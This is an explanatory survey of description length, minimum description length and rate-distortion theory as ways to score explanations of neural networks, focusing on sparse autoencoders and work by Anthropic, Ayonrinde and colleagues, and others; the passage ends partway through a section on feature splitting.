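# Description length and compression as measures of how good an explanation of a neural network is

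## What description length is and how it applies to neural networks

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Description length is one proposed way to grade such explanations. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit something to a receiver, using a code they agreed on beforehand. On this view, a good explanation of a network shortens the message the receiver needs to rebuild the network's internal numbers, or its behaviour, to a stated accuracy. The idea comes from information theory and statistics, where researchers have used it for about half a century to choose between rival models of the same data.

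### The trouble with human ratings

An alternative is to ask people to judge explanations. A typical explanation is a short label for one component of a network, such as "lizards", and a rater looks at inputs and judges whether the label fits. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for an image-recognition network, checking one label for one neuron (a single unit of the network) against every picture in the test set, with three independent raters, would cost about $600. Raters also make mistakes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, about 13% of judgements were wrong, even though the study deliberately used neurons with clear concepts. These errors matter most when the concept is rare. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a lizard, a rater who errs 13% of the time will correctly mark about 9 of them,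 but will also mark about 129 pictures without one.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost of their whole comparison from $108,000 to $720 by showing raters only the most informative pictures and combining the ratings statistically. Cost is therefore no longer a strong objection for a few hundred neurons, but it still is at the scale of language models. *Sparse autoencoders*, a tool explained below, typically split a model's internal state into between 16,384 and 262,144 parts, according to *DECODE* (2026). One label for each part would cost between $65,000 and $1 million at the reduced price of roughly $4 a label, assuming that price carries over from pictures to text.

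Expert labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or word-piece) just before the current one. Over 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the head's highest attention in only 42% of cases. Careful people could disagree about whether 42% is enough to justify the label.

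Many researchers now use a language model to rate explanations because, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) puts it, manual assessment of descriptions "does not scale". This removes most of the expense, but the score then depends on the model that does the judging. Machine-written explanations can also be compared with published ones, but the model writing them may have memorised the published ones. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model that wrote their explanations, Claude Opus 4.1, had done so for at least one of the tasks. Counting bits is appealing because it doesn't need a judge. Given a code, a description and a tolerance, a simple procedure can decode the description, measure the error and count the length.

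### Codes and entropy

A code is an agreed rule that turns messages into bits and back. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and suppose that a sender wants to report 1,000 flips to a receiver who knows about the bias. The plain method writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails and uses 1,000 bits. A better method takes the flips in pairs and gives the commonest pair the shortest codeword:

| Pair | Probability | Codeword |
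|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.81 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 0.09 | 10 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 110 |
| tails, tails | 0.01 | 111 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can read the stream from left to right and always knows where one pair ends. The average pair costs 1.29 bits, and 1,000 flips cost about 645. Longer blocks do better still, down to a floor that Claude Shannon identified in 1948 and named *entropy*. For a coin with probability p of heads, the entropy per flip is

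H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which comes to 0.469 bits when p is 0.9. A thousand flips therefore cost about 469 bits on average. Shannon's coding theorem, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, set out in these sender-and-receiver terms, guarantees that the best code for a whole message comes within one bit of the entropy and that no code does better on average.

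The formula also shows why choosing a code amounts to assigning probabilities. An outcome with probability P gets an ideal codeword of −log₂ P bits: about 0.15 bits for a head here and 3.32 for a tail. (Fractions of a bit make sense when the sender encodes many flips together.) Conversely, every code of this kind implies a probability for each outcome, and shorter codewords imply higher probabilities. A sender who wrongly believed that the coin landed heads 80% of the time would design a code that uses about 522 bits for a sequence with 900 heads, 53 more than a code based on the correct probability. Predicting data well is therefore equivalent to describing it briefly, which makes description length a candidate measure of how good an explanation is.

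The two parties must fix the code before they see the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, points out that anyone who has already seen a sequence can design a code that transmits it as the single bit 1. If the code is fixed in advance, the chance that it shortens a run of fair coin flips by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, so a large saving is strong evidence that the data contain a regularity that the code exploits.

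### Two-part codes and the minimum description length principle

The receiver in the coin example knew the bias. Usually nobody does, and the sender has to convey the regularity as well as the data. A *two-part code* does this openly. The message first states a model M, then states the data D with the model's help, and its total length is

L(M) + L(D|M).

For the coin, the sender could first transmit the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits because there are 1,001 possibilities, and then transmit the flips in 469 bits. The total of 479 bits is still less than half of 1,000. For a fair coin, sending the number of heads would barely shorten the encoding of the flips, so the sender would do better to leave it out.

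In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which recommends the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. Grünwald illustrates it with points scattered on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large deviations that also have to be described. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points passes through all of them, but takes so many bits to state that nothing is gained. The shortest total description uses a curve between these extremes, which captures the trend and leaves the rest as noise. MDL therefore penalises a model for memorising its data without needing a separate rule against it.

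The weak point is L(M). Once a model assigns probabilities to data, L(D|M) follows from them, but there is no equally natural code for the models themselves. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. The problem is worse for neural networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes considerable freedom in specifying a two-part code for a network, because the probabilities chosen for the weights determine which networks count as simple. The sender must also round the weights to some precision, and that choice changes how many bits each part takes. When the "model" is an explanation, the person who proposes it often proposes its code too, so a low bit count is hard to interpret without knowing who chose the code and when.

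In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure the complexity of trained networks without writing down the weights, using a method called *prequential coding*. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, training procedure and unlabelled images. The sender transmits the labels for a first batch of images, using the untrained network's predictions as the code. Both then train their copies on that batch and use the improved predictions to code the next one. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and, by repeating the training, the finished network too. The network's description length is the number of bits sent minus the number the finished network would have needed to code the same labels. On two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this length tracked the gap between performance on training images and performance on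 new ones, with correlations above 0.9. This is good evidence that a network's description length corresponds to something real about how well it generalises, but a short description length of this kind doesn't explain how the network works.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The choice of code is arbitrary, and the nearest thing to a code that beats all the others is a general-purpose programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Ten thousand 1s in a row have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A typical record of 10,000 fair coin flips has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. The two theories agree for the biased coin, since the shortest program for a long run of n flips is about n·H(p) bits long, plus terms that grow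 more slowly than n.

The length of the shortest program that prints a string depends on the programming language, but Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard argument that the choice of language hardly matters for long strings. Suppose the shortest program for some string is in Java. Someone who may only use LISP can write a Java compiler in LISP, put it in front of the Java program, and print the same string. The shortest LISP program is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of that compiler, and the same reasoning works in reverse. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference stays below a constant that does not depend on the string.

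The constant matters more for short strings. A compiler from one language to another can be many thousands of bits long, so if two explanations of a network differ by a few hundred bits, changing the language can reverse which one is shorter. Grünwald makes the same point about small data sets, where the winning hypothesis may depend on details of the language's syntax. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so in practice researchers use restricted codes whose lengths they can calculate, and treat Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal that those lengths approximate from above.

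### Tolerance

So far the receiver has recovered the data exactly, but explanations almost never aim for that. Exact recovery also hardly makes sense for the real-valued numbers inside a network, because each further decimal place takes more bits. Shannon noted in 1948 that with a continuous source, the practical aim is transmission "to within a given tolerance". Rate-distortion theory, which grew out of his remark, concerns the minimum number of bits needed once the sender and receiver agree on the largest acceptable error.

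The coin again gives a clean answer. If the receiver will accept a fraction D of wrong flips, the minimum falls to H(p) − H(D) bits per flip, a formula that Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives from first principles. For 1,000 flips at 90% heads it gives these limits:

| Share of wrong flips accepted | Bits needed |
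|---|---|
| none | 469 |
| 1% | 388 |
| 5% | 183 |
| 10% | 0 |

These figures are limits for very long sequences; a real code for only 1,000 flips needs somewhat more bits. In the last row, where the tolerance is 10%, the sender can send nothing, because a receiver who writes "heads" 1,000 times will be wrong about only a tenth of the flips. But this loses every tail, and for many purposes only the tails were of interest. A bit count therefore means very little without its tolerance, and the lengths of two explanations can be compared only at the same tolerance, measured in the same way.

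For numbers, the usual measure of error is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt value. Interpretability papers often convert it into the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the average. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve around zero. With no bits, the receiver can only guess zero, and the FVE is 0. With one bit, the sender's best option is to report the sign. The receiver then guesses a typical value on that side, which brings the FVE to about 0.64. A second bit lets the sender report which of four ranges the value falls in, which raises the FVE to about 0.88. Each extra bit raises the FVE by less than the one before, so the choice of how many bits to send matters a good deal.

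### Activations, parameters and features

A neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Its *parameters*, also called weights, are numbers that are learned during training and then stay fixed. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes, which depend on the input. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer passes 768 activations to the next.

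Those 768 numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single activation tends to respond to many unrelated things and a single concept tends to be spread over many activations. The most common way to try to separate the concepts is with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list corresponds to a *feature*, a direction in the space of activations that ideally represents one concept. The decoder multiplies each non-zero number by its feature's direction and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once.

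*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the example of an openly available SAE for GPT-2 with a dictionary of 25,000 features. On average, 65 features are active on a token, and the reconstruction explains 93% of the variance. The average number of active features, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity. Researchers use it as a proxy for interpretability because interpretability ratings are slow to collect and cannot directly guide training. L0 is a rough proxy because it ignores the size of the dictionary, and picking 65 features out of 25,000 takes more information than picking 65 out of 1,000.

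An SAE fits the two-part scheme quite naturally, and Ayonrinde and colleagues present it that way. The decoder corresponds to the model, and the sender transmits its 25,000 directions once. The list of active features and their strengths corresponds to the data given the model, and the sender transmits a new list for every token. The tolerance limits either the error in the rebuilt activations or how much the network's predictions worsen when those activations replace the real ones.

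The second kind of tolerance concerns *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. An explanation can reproduce a set of numbers well and still misdescribe their role. To test for this, researchers *ablate* a feature (remove or weaken it) or *steer* with it (force it to be strong), and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for instance, has a language model judge whether a feature's description matches the text the network writes when the feature is steered, compared with when it is ablated. MDL on its own doesn't provide such a test. Rissanen insisted that a model only needs to capture regularities in the data and need not be a true account of whatever produced them. That is reasonable for a statistician who wants forecasts, but a short account of the wrong mechanism fails an interpretability researcher,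 who wants to know what the network is doing.

### What a description describes

Proposals for scoring explanations differ in what the receiver has to rebuild. With SAEs, the receiver rebuilds the activations for each input. Other methods describe the parameters, so the receiver rebuilds the network or a simpler one that does nearly the same thing. The remaining option is to describe only input-output behaviour, such as the network's answer to each question or how often it is right.

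An accurate description of one of these targets may not describe the others. Renumbering the neurons in one layer and adjusting the neighbouring layers to match changes the list of parameters without changing the network's behaviour. A lookup table of every input with its output would describe the behaviour perfectly but not how the network produces it. An SAE can describe the activations at one layer very well and leave out the arithmetic that produced them. A bit count for one target is therefore no substitute for a bit count for another, and "compressing the network" can refer to quite different things in different papers.

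Theorists of generalisation have run into the same ambiguity. Yang and colleagues observe that research on the information in a network's weights has developed separately from research on the information in its internal representations. They prove that when training data shape the part of the network that produces the representation, the information count for the representation gains an extra term, which is at most the description length of the parameters. The bound does not work in reverse, so a compact representation guarantees nothing about the parameters.

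The choice of target also determines what a checker has to do. To confirm a claimed description length, someone must decode the description, compare the result with the original and count the bits. Counting is easy, but the difficulty of the comparison varies. It may take little computation if a few thousand stored activations are enough, or a great deal if the claim covers every possible input. Checking only a sample doesn't show whether the description is accurate on other inputs. In any case, the checker can establish that a description of this length exists, but it is much harder to show that no shorter one does.

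A better score may not mean better understanding. Computers generate "random" numbers by feeding a short seed into a short program. Anyone who has both can reproduce millions of digits exactly, so the digits have a very short description. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the output of a strong generator looks like pure noise to an observer with realistic computing power and no access to the seed. Even someone who has the program and the seed can say little about the millionth digit without running the program. A very short description of a neural network might likewise be correct and easy to verify, but not help a person predict what the network will do next or repair it.

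## Anthropic's 2023 test for the right number of features

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to decide in advance how many features its dictionary will hold. A dictionary with too few misses concepts or lumps them together, while one with too many may split a real feature into several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives an example from a small language model. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 features had many more. It is hard to tell from this whether the network has one base64 feature, three or dozens.

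The usual measures, squared error and the average number of active features, don't show how many features a dictionary should have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of increasing size on one layer of GPT-2. The squared error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 features to 1.21 at 49,152. The average number of active features stayed between 42 and 44 from 3,072 features onwards.

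### Features as the simplest factorization

Anthropic's interpretability team suggested choosing the number of features by counting bits. The suggestion appeared in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), informal notes that the team compared to remarks at a lab meeting. The researchers admitted that they did not really know what a feature was. They wondered whether defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations" could answer that question and also determine how many features there are.

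To factorize the activations, collect them in a matrix A with one row per token, and write

A = SD.

Each row of the dictionary D gives one feature's direction. The sparse code S has one row per token and one column per feature, and nearly all its entries are zero. The *total information* is the number of bits needed to send S and D as a two-part code, with D as the model. To estimate it, the team sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, treated the share of entries in each bin as a probability P, counted −log₂ P bits for each entry in that bin, and added up the bits for both matrices.

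A larger dictionary makes D longer, but it may also allow fewer active features per token. Suppose that 100 features with 5 active describe some activations as accurately as 1,000 features with 2 active. If the non-zero values spread evenly over the bins, a token takes about 62 bits with the smaller dictionary and 34 with the larger one. If the activations have 32 dimensions and each number in D takes 5 bits, the extra 900 directions add 144,000 bits. The larger dictionary therefore gives a shorter total description once there are more than about 5,200 tokens. If the data have a true number of features, though, enlarging the dictionary should stop producing such savings once it reaches that number.

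Anthropic tested this on synthetic data. The team generated vectors with a known number of entries, only a few of them non-zero, and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. A dictionary-learning algorithm then tried to recover the original sparse structure by alternating between finding a sparse code for the current dictionary and refitting the dictionary to that code. The team varied the dictionary's size and how strongly the algorithm favoured sparse codes, then plotted each solution's squared error against its total information in bits. The best trade-offs between error and information all came from dictionaries with the correct number of features. Enlarging the dictionary improved the trade-off up to that number and worsened it afterwards, a reversal the team called a "bounce". The dictionaries at the bounce also matched the true feature directions best.

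The synthetic data was built with a true number of features, so the experiment showed that total information can be used to find such a number when it exists. It did not test whether real networks have one. Anthropic left real activations for later, and thought that a bounce there would be significant evidence for "real features". The same notes listed correlated features, which tend to occur together, as a separate worry.

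### The result on a real network

Five months later, much the same team studied a real but tiny single-layer language model. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and first looked for the dictionary that minimised the total information of the autoencoder and the data. They found that this total did not generally correspond to sparsity or to how interpretable the features seemed. Runs with hundreds of active features and a low error could have a lower total than sparser runs with a higher error. The layer had only 512 neurons, so describing its activity with several hundred active features hardly simplifies it. The team instead relied on reading features by hand, checking how often each one fired, measuring the reconstruction error and testing on toy models.

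This was a setback for the proposal, but it has more than one possible explanation. The network may have no true number of features, or the code may have assigned the wrong description lengths. Bricken and colleagues leaned towards a third explanation, conjecturing that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features and that a smaller one returns a coarser summary of the same set. In that case, finding the correct number would matter less than it first seemed.

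### A precedent from image processing

Researchers in signal processing had already worked out a more careful bit count for dictionaries. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, cut photographs into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and described each patch y as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, with coefficients a and a leftover error e. Their total was

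L(e | a, D) + L(a | D) + L(D).

The message includes the error, so the receiver recovers the image exactly and nobody has to choose a tolerance. For a dictionary of p directions with k active, the sender uses log₂ p bits to state k, log₂(p choose k) bits to identify the active directions, one bit for the sign of each coefficient, and the rest for the coefficients' sizes. In an example that Ramírez and Sapiro plotted, identifying the active directions took more bits than stating the sizes of their coefficients.

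Their algorithms choose the dictionary's size by adding or removing directions for as long as the total falls. On one standard test image, a photograph of boats, three versions of the search gave these results:

| Search | Directions kept | Bits per pixel | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start large and prune | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Start empty and add | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Start empty and add, with partial refitting | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

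The uncompressed image takes 8 bits per pixel, so all three compress it well. Their totals differ by less than 2%, while their sizes differ more than eightfold. Each search can stop at a different local optimum, so the totals in the table aren't necessarily the best possible for each size. Still, someone who wanted to know how many features the photograph "has" could get an answer of 20 or 170. This didn't trouble Ramírez and Sapiro, who treated their probability models as tools and not as claims about what the data is really like. They mainly wanted to clean up noisy images without tuning settings by hand, and their method did about as well as a carefully tuned one. An interpretability researcher who hopes that the minimum marks the real features has more reason to worry about how shallow it is.

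Their rule for encoding the dictionary raises another difficulty. It gives each number in D about ½ log₂ n bits of precision, where n is the number of patches to describe. The largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* would then take about 1.1 billion bits, which is only 0.14 bits for each of the 8 billion activation vectors. With that much data, the bits needed to describe D barely limit its size, and the remaining limit is the extra bits needed to pick features from a longer list. One way around this is to set the penalty for each direction by hand. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) trains with such a penalty, which depends on the largest coefficient the direction ever takes, so a direction that no input uses adds nothing to the penalty.

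### Whether dictionaries have a correct size

The test assumes that there is a right number of features to find, which Leask and colleagues doubted. They called a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones), and argued that SAEs do not find such a set.

To test completeness, they added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the combined dictionary included it twice. The features that helped were mostly those with directions unlike any in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". This isn't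 a serious problem for a bit count, since the true number of features could be larger than either dictionary.

There is less support for the idea that features are atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 directions and used about 4 of them for each feature. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so many features probably contain something beyond their listed parts.

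They illustrated the cause with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each of three colours and three shapes has six features, two of them active on each input. A larger dictionary can have one feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", with only one active on each input, so sparsity favours it. Which dictionary takes fewer bits depends on the code. Ignoring activation strengths, naming any two of six features takes about 3.9 bits, and naming one of nine takes 3.2. But a code that assumes one colour and one shape per input needs 3.2 bits with either dictionary, and the six-feature dictionary then takes fewer bits in total because it is shorter.

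The description length of real activations may therefore keep falling after the dictionary has passed the "true" number of features, because common combinations of features get their own entries. In data where features combine at random, few combinations recur often enough for that, which may be why the description length in Anthropic's synthetic tests began to rise so clearly past the true number.

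### Whether sparsity has a correct value

An SAE with the right number of features can also learn the wrong ones if its L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. At 18 it learned many correct features along with some blends, and at 5 every feature was a blend. When the L0 was too low, the SAE could reduce its reconstruction error by mixing each feature with others that tended to occur with it and subtracting those that tended not to. At an L0 of 5, the blended dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit.

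Two dictionaries with the same size and the same L0 take roughly the same number of bits, so the blended one would do better here on a score that combines bits with error. The correct dictionary does better only if the error tolerance is strict enough to push L0 up towards 11, where it can rebuild the activations almost exactly. With a loose tolerance, the blended dictionary gives the shorter description. Whether a bit count identifies the true features can therefore depend on the tolerance.

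Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also objected that one can't use the MDL score of Ayonrinde and colleagues to choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal error. That objection doesn't apply to a total description length that includes the error, like Ramírez and Sapiro's, but such a total depends on how precisely the sender must state the error.

Their own guide to L0 is the average similarity between pairs of feature directions, which is not measured in bits. This similarity rises when features blend, and in the toy model it was lowest at the true L0. On two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks also peaked near 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The curves can be nearly flat over a wide range, so the method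 is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding an exact optimum.

The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 features on the same 50-feature toy model, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and some blending remained even at that value. Searching for the right number of features while holding sparsity fixed may therefore give the wrong answer.

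Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, made the best recent case that a true dictionary exists. They assumed that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that all combinations of K features occur, with richly varying strengths. They proved that under these conditions no other dictionary can describe every input with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features on some input. "The simplest factorization" therefore has a definite meaning when the conditions hold. But they are demanding, and the coloured shapes don't meet them because no input is both red and blue.

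They also proved that, at the right sparsity, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common true features, which supports the earlier conjecture that the exact number matters less. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger one. A feature for words beginning with "a" faded in medium-sized dictionaries, replaced by features for "ab" and "ap", but came back in the largest. It no longer faded when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. Some of the splitting that Leask and colleagues saw may also come from a tight limit on active features, since they used the same sparsity penalty at every size. But about 30% of the features did not persist, and Peng and colleagues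 have not yet repeated the test on the internal layers of a language model that writes text.

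## Scoring sparse autoencoders by the bits they need

A researcher can compare dictionaries without assuming that any of them is the true one. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this in October 2024, when they proposed choosing between SAEs by description length. They claimed only that features make up explanations and that the shorter of two equally good explanations is better. Unlike Anthropic, they did not propose a definition of features. They call the SAE that meets a chosen tolerance in the fewest bits the *MDL-SAE*. They presented the idea at a workshop of the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference.

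Sparsity alone is an inadequate measure of interpretability. A researcher who cares only about lowering L0, the average number of active features per input, can widen the dictionary until every input has its own feature. L0 is then 1, the best possible value, but the dictionary has only memorised the data.

### The message and its length

In the two-part code for an SAE, the sender transmits the decoder once and a new list of active features and strengths for every token. Each list takes at most about

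L0(B + log₂ D)

bits, where D is the number of features in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each strength. Each active feature needs log₂ D bits to say which one it is and B bits to say how strong it is. Lowering L0 shortens the list, but keeping the same error with fewer active features usually requires a larger dictionary, which makes each feature more expensive to name. The shortest message therefore tends to lie somewhere between a small dictionary with many active features and a huge one with very few.

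To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues follow five steps:

1. Set a tolerance, for either the squared error or the network's predictions.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different dictionary sizes and sparsities, that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the feature strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance, to find how many bits each strength needs.
4. Sort each feature's rounded strengths into a histogram, calculate its entropy, and add up the entropies of all the features.
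5. Pick the SAE with the smallest total.

The fourth step gives a lower figure than the simple bound because the bound includes bits for the order in which the active features are listed, which the receiver doesn't need. If a dictionary has 25,000 features that all fire equally often, and 65 are active on an average token, stating which ones are active takes about 652 bits by the entropy method, compared with 950 by the bound.

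The third step uses the same precision for every feature. A reader commenting on the forum version suggested giving fewer bits to on-off features. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that the entropy already accounts for some of this, since a feature that takes only two values never needs more than one bit. The same reader asked whether one SAE could be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected that this could happen when all features share one precision, but had not tested it rigorously. If so, which SAE scores better may depend on the tolerance chosen in the first step.

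### The arithmetic for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrated the bound with an SAE that has 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, for layer 8 of GPT-2. They allowed 7 bits for each strength, because strengths are never negative and 8-bit rounding therefore needs no sign bit. They compared this SAE with two extremes. One sends the 768 raw activations, and the other uses a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so that dictionary needs 50,257¹²⁸ features.

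| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature per possible text | 1 × (7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257) | 2,006 |

The published figure for the last row, 13,993 bits, doesn't follow from the formula. After a forum reader calculated 1,999 bits for naming the feature, Ayonrinde and colleagues explained that they had multiplied this number by the 7 bits for the strength, whereas the formula adds them. With the 7 bits added, the SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but the memorising dictionary's code is only about 40% longer, rather than ten times as long.

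A larger problem with the comparison to raw activations, which Ayonrinde and colleagues partly acknowledged, is that only the SAE loses information. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) reported that GPT-2's average prediction loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45 when this SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations. A fairer comparison would round the raw activations until they, like the SAE, explained only about 93% of the variance. According to rate-distortion theory, the minimum needed for this is at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92, bits per number, which comes to about 1,470 bits per token. The minimum would be lower if some activations vary much more than others, or if they are correlated. The SAE also needs fewer bits, about 1,107 or less, if the sender uses the entropy method. Most of the apparent fourfold saving therefore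 comes from allowing the SAE more error, and these figures don't show whether the SAE would need fewer bits than a good code for the raw activations that allowed the same error.

### The cost of the decoder

None of these figures includes the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues left it out on the grounds that its cost per token becomes negligible with enough data. For the GPT-2 SAE, the decoder has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each. At 7 bits a number it takes about 134 million bits, and its share of the message depends on how many tokens the sender describes:

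| Tokens described | Decoder, bits per token | Total, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13,440 | 14,845 |
| 100,000 | 1,344 | 2,749 |
| 1 million | 134 | 1,539 |
| 100 million | 1 | 1,406 |

For fewer than about 34,000 tokens, sending the raw activations at 7 bits each would take fewer bits than sending the SAE's description. Bloom trained the SAE on 300 million tokens, and over that many the decoder adds less than half a bit per token.

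This argument only works if the dictionary stays the same size as the data grow. Consider a dictionary that stores every activation vector in a collection of 100 million tokens. To transmit a token, the sender names its entry, which takes 27 bits. If we didn't count the decoder, this would be about 50 times fewer bits than the SAE needs. But each entry is a full activation vector and takes 5,376 bits to send, so the total is 5,403 bits per token, slightly more than sending the raw activations. The dictionary saves nothing, but we can only see this by counting the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues reached the same conclusion about memorisation without counting the decoder, because their example had a feature for every possible text instead of every text in the data.

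### Features that can be read one at a time

A short description may be impossible to interpret. A decoder with several non-linear layers could probably rebuild the activations from fewer bits than an SAE's decoder, which only adds up directions. But the effect of each number in the description would then depend on all the others, so nobody could say what it meant on its own. With 25,000 features, a reader might have to learn the interactions between more than 312 million pairs.

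Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore added a demand that they call *independent additivity*. The explanation of several features together must be approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

The sum is ordinary vector addition for activations, but for English labels it is closer to a list, as when "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" together describe a toy. If the condition holds, a researcher can also strengthen one feature and predict the effect without checking which others are active.

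The demand also affects how to count bits. They argue that if each feature has its own explanation, the total length should be the sum of the lengths for each feature. The fourth step of the procedure therefore adds up separate entropies, even though a code that used information about which features tend to occur together could be shorter. They allow one exception, for features arranged in a tree, where a "child" feature can be active only if its "parent" is. The sender can then skip the child whenever the parent is off, and a person can still read each tree separately.

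Independent additivity is weaker than it sounds, because any decoder that adds up directions satisfies it. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that the raw activations of GPT-2 satisfy it, although elsewhere they use raw activations as their example of something too entangled to interpret. The condition rules out a class of unreadable decoders, but a feature can meet it and still respond to unrelated inputs.

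### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the procedure by training SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They varied the dictionary size and L0, and compared SAEs that reached a squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each non-zero strength to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001, so they used that precision.

The description length was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, much like the bounce in Anthropic's synthetic tests. The features at the minimum looked like long pen strokes that could belong to several digits. In narrower dictionaries with a high L0, the features looked like small fragments or faint patterns over the whole picture, and most of the bits encoded feature strengths. In very wide dictionaries with a low L0, the features resembled entire digits from the training data, and the dictionaries needed more bits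 to specify which features were active. Some of the widest dictionaries overfitted, and Ayonrinde and colleagues had to stop training them early.

Strokes are a sensible way to break up handwriting, so this result is encouraging, but it is small. The SAEs described pictures of digits rather than the activations of a language model, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at samples, without independent raters. Their bit count again left out the decoder, although MNIST has only 60,000 training pictures. At 5 bits per number, every 1,000 features would add about 65 bits per picture if the decoder's bits were divided among only those pictures. Including the decoder would therefore make the widest dictionaries score even worse, and might move the minimum towards narrower ones.

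### When splitting a feature saves bits

Splitting a feature into narrower ones can be useful, as when separate features for quantifiers and category theory replace a general feature for mathematical terms. It can also be wasteful. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of features that all represented the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues argued that L0 encourages wasteful splitting, and that counting bits can limit it.

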